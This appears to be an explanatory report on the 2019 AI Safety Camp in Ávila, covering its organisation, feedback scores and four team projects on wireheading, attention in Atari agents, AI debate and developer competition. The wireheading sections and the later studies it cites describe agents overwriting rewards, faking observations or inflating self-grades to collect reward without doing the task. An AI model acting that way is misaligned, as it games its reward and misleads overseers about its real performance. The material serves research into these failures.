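# The third AI Safety Camp (Ávila, Spain, 2019): projects and outcomes

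## What was the Ávila camp and how was it run?

The third AI Safety Camp was a ten-day research retreat in Ávila, in central Spain, in the spring of 2019. Twenty-eight people worked in nine teams on problems in AI safety, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend and do not cause serious harm. AI Safety Camp's public list of outputs includes four of the teams, which had fifteen members in total.

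AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme that has run since 2018, in which newcomers form teams and try AI safety research. In a fundraising appeal for its eleventh edition, it described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel". By its own statistics, about 134 teams took part in the first ten editions. Most of the later editions met online, but the first three met in person, on Gran Canaria in April 2018, outside Prague in October 2018, and in Ávila in 2019.

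### Purpose and format

Many people hoped to do AI safety research, but few experts had time to train or organise them. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, a project proposal from early 2018, the six founding organisers suggested that newcomers learn by doing a project together. Experts would help only where their time was most useful, by spending a session or two refining the research question at the start and reading the draft at the end.

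In a 2018 post about the first camp, Linda Linsefors and a co-author recall that the idea also came from her own search for people to work with. She went to a London conference in November 2017 looking for a "multiplayer solution" that would help others in the same position. According to the post, that camp had no teachers and did not try to persuade anyone that AI safety mattered. Participants had to believe that already, and each team's members had to know enough between them to get some research done.

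A camp began with an application form and an interview. Accepted applicants then proposed research topics, noted which proposals they would like to work on, and joined a series of calls to form teams around the most popular ones. Each person joined one team, which worked on a single topic. Teams then prepared online, which took about six weeks for the first camp. Some teams divided up the reading, and some wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers. The preparation was meant to keep reading to a minimum during the in-person research sprint.

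No timetable for the Ávila sprint has been found, but it probably resembled the one in Gran Canaria, since the founders asked anyone who wanted to run a later edition to keep to their general format. In Gran Canaria, the teams did two days of research, presented their ideas on day four and took that afternoon off. Days five and six mixed research with support sessions. In "research ducking", one person explains a problem aloud to a partner, much as programmers explain a bug to a rubber duck. In a "Hamming circle", a small group helps each member in turn with whatever that person is most stuck on. Day seven was free, and the final research period ended with presentations on day ten.

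The proposal also set out criteria for a good camp question. It had to be tractable in a short time, close to current work (the "future work" section of a recent paper was a good place to look), and easy to split among several people. The organisers admitted that these criteria would push teams towards incremental research. They accepted this because they were trying, at least partly, to produce new researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

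The founders also expected three out of five teams to finish the camp with initial results and a first draft that advisers found promising. They hoped for at least three draft papers that the research community found promising within six months, and at least three participants with funding or a research post within a year. There is no record of whether the Ávila organisers adopted these targets or set their own.

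### What the first two camps had taught

The founders had planned the Gran Canaria camp as a small pilot, but 32 people applied, far too many for the 12-person apartment they had reserved. They booked a whole hostel instead and ran the full programme three months early. As a result, they rushed their documents and compared venues poorly. Most of the founders were exhausted by the end, and some of the participants took over organising the second camp.

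Linsefors and her co-author identified two things to fix: how people joined and how large teams were. The organisers had tried to settle people, topics and teams all at once, and had accepted applicants on condition that they found a team, which left those applicants uncertain. One team of five had split in two because one of its topics was too small for five people, so the post recommends a limit of four per team.

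The other problem was getting outside advice. Senior researchers answered slowly, so if the organisers waited until the topics were fixed, an adviser might not reply in time, but writing earlier meant asking many people who specialised in something else. The first camp never solved this, and teams had to approach advisers themselves. A smaller lesson from the post is that support sessions during working hours got in the way of research and would work better as an optional evening activity.

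The best evidence about the second camp is a feedback form that 21 of the 27 attendees filled in. The form does not name the edition, but respondents mention Prague and rate a venue called Louti, and the averages match, to within rounding, those the organisers list for the October 2018 camp.

The 21 respondents rated the sprint 4.48 out of 5 on average and the venue 4.86. They gave lower scores to the stages before the sprint, with preparation averaging 3.33 and topic generation 3.19. Seven respondents gave topic generation a 1 or a 2. Ten thought the preparation was not intense enough, while two thought it was too intense.

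The comments explain much of this. One respondent wanted the organisers to make every team state a research question before anyone chose a team, because many topics only described an interesting area and nobody could tell what the group meant to accomplish. Another wanted topics to be deeper and more concrete before the vote. One team had formed, according to a member, only because its members' preferences matched nobody else's. Several people wanted more guidance or mentoring, and one said the interview had led them to expect more support from senior researchers than they got. Others suggested small compulsory deliverables or regular progress reports. The replies on team size supported the Gran Canaria advice. Fourteen people said four members was ideal, five said three, and nobody wanted five.

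### The camp in Ávila

In 2018 the organisers planned to hold the third camp around March 2019 in Blackpool, England, at the EA Hotel, which offered researchers free accommodation. The reason for the move to Spain is not on record. AI Safety Camp's statistics give the dates as 26 April to 5 May 2019 and the location as "Madrid". But participants Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) write in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that they did the major work for their paper at the third camp "in Avila, Spain". Ávila is roughly 100 kilometres from Madrid, so "Madrid" is probably shorthand for the nearest big city. Neither source names the venue.

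Eight people organised the camp: Remmelt Ellen, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Kristina Nemcova, Brandon Perry, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Johannes Heidecke. Ellen had helped found the programme, and Heidecke and Nemcova had helped run the Prague camp. Seven of the 40 people who got a place were also organisers, and five of those seven had taken part in an earlier camp. Twelve of the 40 did not come, and the statistics do not include the reasons.

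The figures below are the organisers' own, and the scores are averages out of 5.

| | Gran Canaria, April 2018 | Prague, October 2018 | Ávila, April–May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| Accepted | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Attended | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 | €750 |
| Feedback forms | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| Preparation | 3.59 | 3.33 | 3.85 |
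| Topic generation | 4.17 | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Research sprint | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.23 |
| Own team | 4.30 | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| Camp as a whole | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.46 |

Small errors are likely. For Gran Canaria, Linsefors and her co-author counted 32 applicants and 25 acceptances, where the statistics have 31 and 27.

No public document describes a change that the Ávila organisers made in response to the Prague feedback. The scores are consistent with such a change, since preparation, topic generation and team formation all went up, and Prague participants had complained about those parts. But topic generation had scored 4.17 at the first camp, so Prague may have been a bad year for it. With about 20 to 25 replies per camp, from largely different people, a few unhappy respondents can shift an average by a couple of tenths. Some of the Ávila respondents may also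 have been rating a camp they had helped to run, since many organisers had places as participants.

Ávila scored lowest of the three camps for the research sprint, participants' own teams and the camp as a whole, though these scores were still good, all above 4. Its lowest mark was 3.31, for socialising. The statistics show this as a steep fall from Prague, but the two scores are not comparable, because the Prague question ran from "too little" to "too much", with 3 as the ideal answer, while 5 was best on the Ávila form.

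The organisers described the camp differently to different audiences. When advertising the next camp, planned for Toronto in 2020, AI Safety Camp referred to "three successful European camps", but in a note attached to the statistics it called the third "probably our least well-organised edition". The note is more credible, since an organiser has little reason to invent a failing, but it does not explain what went wrong. Participants rated how well informed they had been at 4.62, the best result of the three camps, which gives no obvious sign that they noticed a breakdown in communication.

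There is also no list of advisers, but the acknowledgements in the wireheading paper show what help one team received. Majha and colleagues thank Tom Everitt, on whose earlier work they build, and Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, for feedback on the topic proposal. The founders had thought outside advice most useful at this stage. The team also describe their discussions with Gavenčiak, one of the camp's organisers, as invaluable throughout the project. Mikhail Yagudin, who had been on a Prague team with Gavenčiak, commented on the work.

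### The teams

After the Gran Canaria camp, each team wrote a short summary of its work, and the organisers published the summaries together. No such collection appears to be public for Ávila, so information about its projects comes from the list of outputs and the teams' own texts.

| Team, as listed | Members | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agents | Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar, Davide Zagami | Paper |
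| RL Attention | Dmitry Nikulin, Sebastian Kosch, Fabian Steuer, Hoagy Cunningham | Blog post |
| Debate | Vojta Kovarik, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden, Rajashree Agrawal | Blog post |
| Modeling Cooperation | Jonas Müller, Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov | Software |

The first team studied wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward, observations or beliefs to score highly without doing its task. The second studied attention in game-playing agents. Attention is a neural network component that weights some parts of the input more than others. The third team worked on debate, a proposed training method in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. It had five members, one more than the maximum recommended by the first camp's organisers. The fourth team built a mathematical model of competition between AI developers.

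Three of the fifteen (Sarkar, Lindner and Steuer) had been on Prague teams. Steuer's Prague project was also about visualising what goes on inside a reinforcement learning agent, so at least one member of the attention project was already interested in its topic.

That leaves five teams with no listed output, and their topics are unknown. If everyone belonged to a single team and all fifteen listed people came to Spain, the missing teams had thirteen members, or two to three each. These teams may still have produced something, because the list depends on people sending in their work and has other gaps. For example, it omits Gran Canaria's bounded rationality team, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had funded to continue. Still, the list includes eight of Prague's ten teams and only four of Ávila's nine, and incomplete records may not explain the whole difference.

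Two of the four projects, those on wireheading and attention, concern reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some results of its actions. At each step the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number (usually between 0 and 1 in the formal model that Majha and colleagues use). The reward function is the rule that produces this number from what the agent observes or brings about. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of present and future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer's goal affects this calculation only through the reward function. Majha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt. The robot can avoid the loss by cleaning the room, but also by closing its eyes.

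## What did two teams find about reinforcement learning agents?

The wireheading team identified six places where an agent could tamper with its own workings to collect reward, and simulated four of them. The attention team made a game-playing agent focus on a few parts of the screen, with little loss of score in most of the games they tried. Later research casts doubt on one claim from each project.

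### From AIXI to an agent that can reach its own parts

The word "wireheading" goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Majha and colleagues study the equivalent behaviour in AI agents.

They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI has unlimited computing power and makes very few assumptions about its environment, which it treats as an unknown computer program. At each step it keeps every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, and gives a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of each course of action, and chooses the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

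AIXI is also "dualistic", meaning that it stands outside its environment, so its actions cannot affect its own sensors, memory or reward function. A real agent, by contrast, runs on hardware that is part of the world. Nobody had a working theory of fully embedded agents, so the team studied partially embedded ones. They drew diagrams with arrows showing what affects what, and each new diagram let the agent's actions affect more of its own parts.

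In the first diagram, the agent can affect the two signals it receives at each step, the reward and the observation. The second diagram adds the functions that produce these signals. A human programmer writes the reward function, while the observation function turns the state of the world into sensor readings. The agent now has four ways to tamper, but only two increase its reward. It can overwrite the reward signal, or rewrite the reward function so that every state of the world gives the maximum reward. False sensor readings don't increase its reward, because reward still depends on the true state of the world.

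The third diagram drops that assumption. A real reward function has no direct access to the world and must rely on sensor readings. When reward depends on observations, the agent can increase its reward by feeding itself the most rewarding observation, or by changing the observation function so that every state produces it.

One proposed remedy is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world, because a cleaning robot that closes its eyes has no reason to conclude that the dirt has gone. But the agent's beliefs are also stored in its memory, and the fourth diagram adds two more ways to tamper. The agent can overwrite the belief, or replace the procedure that updates its beliefs with one that always returns the most rewarding belief. Majha and colleagues leave open whether perfectly rational updating would remove the incentive.

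An example with invented numbers shows when each kind of tampering earns a robot more points than cleaning. A room has four dirty tiles, and at each step the robot earns 1 point minus 0.25 for every dirty tile. A robot that cleans one tile per step earns 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 2.5. A robot that tampers at the first step and then does nothing earns a total of 4 if the tampering affects its reward, and 0 if it does not.

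| What the robot does | Reward depends on the actual room | Reward depends on the camera image | Reward depends on the robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Overwrites the reward signal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rewrites the reward function | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fakes the camera image (observation signal) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reprograms the camera (observation function) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
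| Overwrites its belief | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Replaces its belief update | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The zeros for camera tampering in the last column apply if the robot accounts for its own tampering when it updates its beliefs. If it treated the fake image as real, it would believe the room was clean and earn 4.

These incentives also depend on how an agent judges its plans. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post that separates several meanings of "wireheading", argues that an agent could score each plan by the values it holds now. It would then reject tampering, since tampering leaves the rubbish on the floor. Another commenter replies that those values might not concern the floor. Neither point applies to the agents in the Ávila paper, which maximise whatever reward they will receive.

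### The simulations

The team tested these ideas in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs a simplified version of AIXI in a web browser. Its worlds are square grids, and the team used grids 7 to 20 tiles wide. The agent receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for hitting a wall. A dispenser somewhere on the grid gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent knows the layout but not the dispenser's location.

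AIXIjs already included a wireheading demo, which Aslanides (2017) describes. If the agent steps on a special blue tile, every later reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps. It then heads straight for the tile and does nothing useful afterwards.

Majha and colleagues ran this demo and built three more versions of the tile. One version rewrote the reward function, one faked the observation signal so that the agent saw reward dispensers all around it, and one changed the observation function with a similar effect. The team did not simulate tampering with beliefs.

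The agent wireheaded in all four simulations. It sometimes missed the opportunity because its computing power was limited, but it wireheaded consistently once the team set a long enough planning horizon. The team did not report the number of runs or the success rates.

The design also made the result almost certain. Aslanides says of the original demo that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward. A reward of 10¹⁶ was available, so the planner only had to find the tile. A harder test would have put the observation-faking tile in a world where reward depended on the true state, to check that the agent ignored it, but the team report no such run.

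### The definitions

Majha and colleagues also define wireheading formally, by comparing policies. For a given environment, D is the set of policies for a dualistic agent and P is the set for a partially embedded one. An environment is "non-simple" if neither set contains all possible policies. The embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if D and P differ in every non-simple environment, and *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if they have no policy in common in any of them. The team interpret the weaker definition as covering agents that may sometimes wirehead, and the stronger one as covering agents that always do. They say they know of no reliable way to tell these agents apart.

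They also admit that the definition may include behaviour that designers would welcome. If an agent corrects a programmer's mistake in its reward function, it has changed its own internals, so the correction counts as wireheading. The team think such a correction is unlikely unless a human is involved. They find it easier to imagine an agent improving its observation function, as a robot might by recalibrating a blurred camera.

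The definition also does not make clear whether D and P contain the policies an agent could follow or only those it would choose. The paper's abstract supports the second reading, since it refers to agents that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones. On the first reading, an agent that could edit its memory but never did would still count as vulnerable.

### Is all other misalignment specification gaming?

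Misalignment is any divergence between an agent's goals and its designers' goals. The team conjecture that it has only two forms, wireheading and specification gaming. In specification gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function as written. Their example is a boat-racing AI that circled one spot to collect a stray reward and never headed for the finishing line.

Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns the wrong goal, is a counterexample. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), whose team formed through a later AI Safety Camp, demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally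 ran past the coin to the end.

The reward function had no flaw, and the agents did not tamper with it. The agents scored badly, whereas an agent that games its reward function or wireheads scores well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the result. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the coin had little effect on the trained agent's behavior. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%.

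Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. A defender of the conjecture could cite this as evidence that the designers specified the training levels badly. But the fix changes the training data, not the reward function, so the failure does not fit the Ávila team's own description of specification gaming.

The conjecture fails for trained neural networks but is more plausible for AIXI-like agents, which calculate the action with the highest expected reward and have no separately learned goal. In fairness to the team, the distinction between reward and learned goal was new. Langosco and colleagues trace the first explicit statements of it to 2019, though informal discussion had begun by 2016.

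### Later studies of wireheading

According to the list of outputs, the team presented a poster at a workshop of the 2019 IJCAI conference on AI. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) give the place and date as Macao, 11–12 August.

Researchers have since looked for wireheading in language models. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, cite the Ávila paper as part of a mainly theoretical literature with few experiments. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

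- **Control:** reward came from an external measure of accuracy.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was its reward.

The last condition encourages what the Ávila team calls tampering with the observation signal, because the model itself writes the reading its reward depends on.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average, but the gap was already about 0.55 when grades did not count toward reward. The incentive to inflate grades explains about 0.37 of the gap, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Mistral reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and wirehead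 at the same time. This form of tampering was easy, since the model only had to write a high number. Africa and Ting caution that larger models may behave differently.

The Ávila team were mainly interested in cases where wireheading is the rational choice. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that a learning agent can fall into wireheading even when it is not rational. Metoyer's agents had artificial "needs" that built up over time, and they earned reward for relieving these needs. Some agents also had an easy action that reset the needs directly. In a task that required finding a key and opening a door, agents with this action learned to succeed in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

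Yet a policy that failed the task could earn a reward of at most 0.75, and on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, at least one policy that completed the task earned more. The best policies tampered once or twice and still completed the task. The Ávila diagrams show what an agent has an incentive to do, so no one could have used them to predict this learning failure.

The Ávila team had suggested the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, for future experiments. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of these environments. In one, where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of real performance. These scores are consistent with observation tampering, but they are weak evidence that the model meant to cheat, because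 the prompts did not explain the task.

### Concentrating attention in Atari agents

The attention team wanted to make it easier to see why a game-playing agent acts as it does. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues (2019) warn in *Regularization and visualization of attention in reinforcement learning agents* that agents can make correct decisions for the wrong reasons and then fail unexpectedly. Researchers often look for such problems with saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced a network's output. These maps tend to be blurry or noisy and do not show relations between objects, such as a ball and a paddle.

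The team rebuilt an agent that Yang and colleagues had designed in 2018. Its early layers detect simple features on the screen. Two attention layers then weight each location, which limits how much of the screen can influence the next action. The weights give a direct clue to which parts of the screen the agent is using. But the early layers shrink the image, so each location in the attention layer corresponds to a large patch of the screen. If the agent spreads its attention over many locations, a map of the weights covers almost the whole screen and is useless.

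The team therefore penalised spread-out attention during training. They treated the attention weights as probabilities p₁ to pₙ and calculated their entropy:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the attention is on one location, and highest when every location gets an equal share. With four locations, it is about 1.39 if all four share the attention equally and 0.69 if only two do. The team added λ × H(p) to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A larger λ makes attention more concentrated, but if it is too large, the agent cannot take account of objects that are far apart.

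They tested agents on six Atari games, including Breakout and BeamRider, and trained each agent for 10 million frames. With λ = 0.0005, training was no slower. In every game except BeamRider, some value of λ clearly reduced entropy without hurting the score. In BeamRider, no agent played well, with or without the penalty.

The new attention maps had a few clear peaks. The team could trace the strongest activations back from one peak through the earlier layers, which produced a tree of the features that had contributed to the agent's action. They built an interactive version for a frame of Breakout. They also tried two established methods for sharpening saliency maps, but the advantage faded with more samples, which suggested that much of the apparent detail was noise.

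Nikulin and colleagues blamed the BeamRider result on too little training, since the designers of their learning algorithm had reported that progress in the game starts only after about 10 million frames. Nikulin's next paper, *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019), casts doubt on this explanation. In it, a version of Yang's agent trained with the same algorithm for 50 million steps averaged 583 points in BeamRider, while a standard network without attention averaged 6,949. An agent with a redesigned attention module scored 6,634, so the older attention design was probably at fault. The new module did not use the entropy penalty, which the paper mentions only as an idea for future work.

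### Do attention maps explain behaviour?

An attention map can suggest an explanation of an agent's behaviour, but confirming it takes an experiment. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents on the basis of saliency maps. Only three of the claims had more direct experimental evidence behind them, and none of the nine that relied on attention maps did.

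Atrey and colleagues then tested the popular claim that an agent playing Breakout had learned to aim at gaps in the wall of bricks. Their maps were bright around a gap, which seemed to support the claim, but when they moved the gap, the bright area did not reliably move with it.

They tested three other kinds of saliency map, so the experiment does not directly refute attention maps. Attention also has an advantage over methods that analyse a network after training, because it limits the information that affects the agent's action. But it shows only where that information came from, not how the agent used it. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues inferred more than that when their map lit up at the end of a tunnel through the bricks. They took this to suggest that the agent regarded shooting the ball through the tunnel as a good strategy. Researchers still build attention into agents to make them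 easier to interpret, as in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025).

The CoinRun study shows why experiments are needed as well. Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps for the part of the network that estimates future reward. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin, which could suggest that the agent was heading for the wall. But when the researchers altered the game so that the agent could pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

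## What did two teams find about AI debate and competition between AI developers?

The debate team repeated a published test of AI debate on pictures of handwritten digits, extended it to pictures of clothing, and built a prototype that learns to classify digits from debates. The modelling team's listed output is software, and there appears to be no public description of the model behind it. Members of both teams kept working on their subjects after the camp, and their later work is better documented.

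### How debate works

Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognize a good one, so a simulated robot can learn backflips from that person's approval. Learning from approval stops working when an AI's answer is too complicated for the person to see its flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI to point them out.

In their game, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

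Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge assesses this one line of argument and ignores everything else about the two places. This is safe only if the agents pick the line that matters most and if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

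They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge that is a fast computer program can settle any problem in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. If it judges a debate between perfect players instead, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

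For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500. The debater must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent points to a false one. The debater then has to split that half and give counts for each part, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

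The proof assumes an opponent who always knows which count is false and a judge who never makes mistakes. People are less reliable, and Irving and colleagues worry that a human judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts their beliefs.

### The MNIST test

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents had the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, received only four or six pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen non-black pixels. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted them better. The agents picked pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, called rollouts, and favours the moves that turn out well.

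The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of the images when the six pixels came from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In an example from OpenAI, where the three authors worked, the image is a 5 and the liar argues for a 6. The liar reveals the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest agent reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

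The higher figures depend on the liar naming a false digit in advance ("precommitting"), which lets the honest agent choose pixels that rule out that digit. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. In that version, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The agents also couldn't misreport a pixel, an advantage for honesty that is rare in real arguments. But they couldn't reveal black pixels, which helped the liar because the honest agent couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line. Successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s.

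### The Ávila team's definitions

The Ávila team did all of their experiments and some of their theory as a camp project. Vojta Kovařík did the rest of the theory, partly during a stay at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their post treats choosing an answer and arguing for it as separate jobs that different agents might do. They call the arguing a debate game. It starts with a question and two answers, and the agents argue until their claims are simple enough for the judge to assess. The judge's verdict sets the first agent's score, between −1 and 1, and the second agent gets the negative of that score.

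The post describes three uses for such a game:

- **Checking an answer:** two AIs debate whether a doubtful answer is correct, or the answer faces a series of rivals and the user discards it if it loses once.
- **Training:** debates between promising answers teach a system which answers to give. The team count AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as an example.
- **Getting a useful answer from powerful AIs:** two AIs answer a question, and the one whose answer wins the debate gets a reward. Kovařík knew of no existing example.

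All of these depend on whether the true answer wins. How often it beats a randomly chosen rival can be a misleading measure of this. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and the true one beats every wrong answer except one. The true answer then wins about 99% of its debates, but if that one wrong answer beats every other answer, a clever debater will always choose it.

The team therefore used a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a choice of answer, which may be random. The "truth-promotion likelihood" is the probability that a debater gives the correct answer when following a Nash equilibrium strategy picked at random.

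In an example with invented scores, a question has one true answer and one false answer. If both debaters give the same answer, each scores 0 on average.

- If the true answer scores 0.4 against the false one, both debaters should choose the truth. This is the only equilibrium, so the likelihood is 1.
- If the true answer scores −0.4, both should choose the lie, and the likelihood is 0.
- If the two answers tie, every choice is an equilibrium, from always telling the truth to always lying. A randomly picked one gives the truth half the time on average, so the likelihood is 0.5.

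With three answers, the result can also be a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the truth beats lie A, lie A beats lie B, and lie B beats the truth, all by the same margin, the best strategy is to choose each answer a third of the time, so the likelihood of the true answer is one third.

### The Ávila experiments

The team rebuilt the MNIST game with a slightly different search method. Their win rates were close to the original ones, and Rohin Shah also called the results comparable in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter. But the team had much less computing power and compared results on 100 images, while Irving and colleagues had used 10,000. With 100 images, a win rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

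The team then ran debates of 4, 6 or 10 pixels, with and without precommitment, and varied the debaters' skill by giving them from 0 to 100,000 rollouts per move. The honest player won more often when the judge received more pixels. With weak debaters, whoever moved second had a large advantage, which mostly disappeared as the debaters got stronger. The team suspected that the second player benefited from having fewer moves to look ahead rather than from reacting to the opponent, which would have helped strong players too. Win rates dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, but the team tested both settings on only 100 images, so the drop may be noise.

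The honest player won somewhat less often on Fashion MNIST, which replaces the digits with small pictures of clothing. The team attributes this to the pictures having far more non-black pixels, which gives the debaters roughly ten times as many possible moves each turn and makes good play harder to find.

The team point out that none of these win rates is a truth-promotion likelihood. Measuring that would have taken more computing power, so they left it for later. The experiments therefore don't test the post's main theoretical idea.

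The prototype came closest to debate's intended use. A neural network guessed the digit in an image, and a debater defended the guess against an opponent that didn't have to commit to a rival digit. The team adjusted the network towards the guess only if it won the debate. The judge received six pixels, and the debaters used 100 rollouts per move.

Training was stable, and the network's accuracy became significantly higher than the honest player's win rate in the same debates. The team thought some of the errors had cancelled out. This is plausible because if a judge mistakes some 5s for 3s and others for 8s, "5" may still be the label that wins most often for images of 5s.

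The network never received the true labels, but some of that information reached it indirectly, because a judge trained in the way Irving and colleagues describe has learned from labelled digits. A more serious limit is that debaters this weak give about the same results as debaters who reveal pixels at random, as the team say in a footnote to their post. The prototype therefore gives almost no evidence that skilled argument helps, though it does show that a network can learn from a judge's verdicts on a few pixels.

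### When does the truth win?

Kovařík returned to this question with Carey in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which cites the Ávila post and studies a simplified game called feature debate. In this game, the world is a long list of facts, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but treats the facts as if they had come up at random, when the debaters chose them. Each debater is rewarded for giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer.

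If a question depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, the debate reaches the true answer, because an honest debater can reveal every relevant fact. If it depends on just one more fact than the debater has turns, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether ten light switches are all on, and they are. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so the judge starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten are on. An honest debater with four turns reveals four switches, which raises the chance to 1 in 64, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge still thinks the true answer is very unlikely. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

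Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on. The judge's belief stays at 50% until the debaters reveal the last switch. If they have too few turns to do that, the best answer for both is "50%", which is never right. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the other has to spend one or more turns explaining away.

Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Each argument then moves the judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), by a fixed amount regardless of order. A short debate favours the side whose case rests on a few strong arguments. For example, if the judge starts undecided, one side might have arguments worth 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the other might have two worth 2 each. After two arguments each, the totals are 4 and 4, and the judge is at 50%.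 If both sides present all their arguments, the totals are 6 and 4, and the judge reaches 88% in favour of the first side.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the speaking order as a practical check. If this changes the scores a lot, the debate's result is probably far from the truth. In Ávila, the weak debaters did badly on this check and the strong ones did better. But a debate can pass the check and still give a wrong answer. In the odd-number question, the order makes no difference and the answer is wrong by half.

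Debaters in the model can only reveal basic facts, whereas a real debater can make a broad claim ("this patch is the dog's ear") and then has to stay consistent with it. Such commitments may be debate's main strength, and Kovařík and Carey think they are critical to making debate work.

Debate is still an active research topic. In 2025 researchers sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It rests on four claims: training has taught the systems to play the game well, the game rewards correct answers, the systems' behaviour stays similar after deployment, and being right most of the time is enough. The Ávila team asked whether the second claim holds, and that question is still open in general. The fourth is hard to accept where one bad action could be disastrous, and the researchers treat high-stakes uses as an extension.

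MNIST debates are also still in use. *My Personal Research Agenda Version 1*, an online post, reports training a system with an asymmetric form of debate and reaching about 95% accuracy, compared with about 90% for "consultancy", in which a single AI argues without an opponent.

### The model of competition between AI developers

According to AI Safety Camp's list, the fourth team's software implements their formal mathematical model. The list doesn't give the model's players, choices, payoffs or results.

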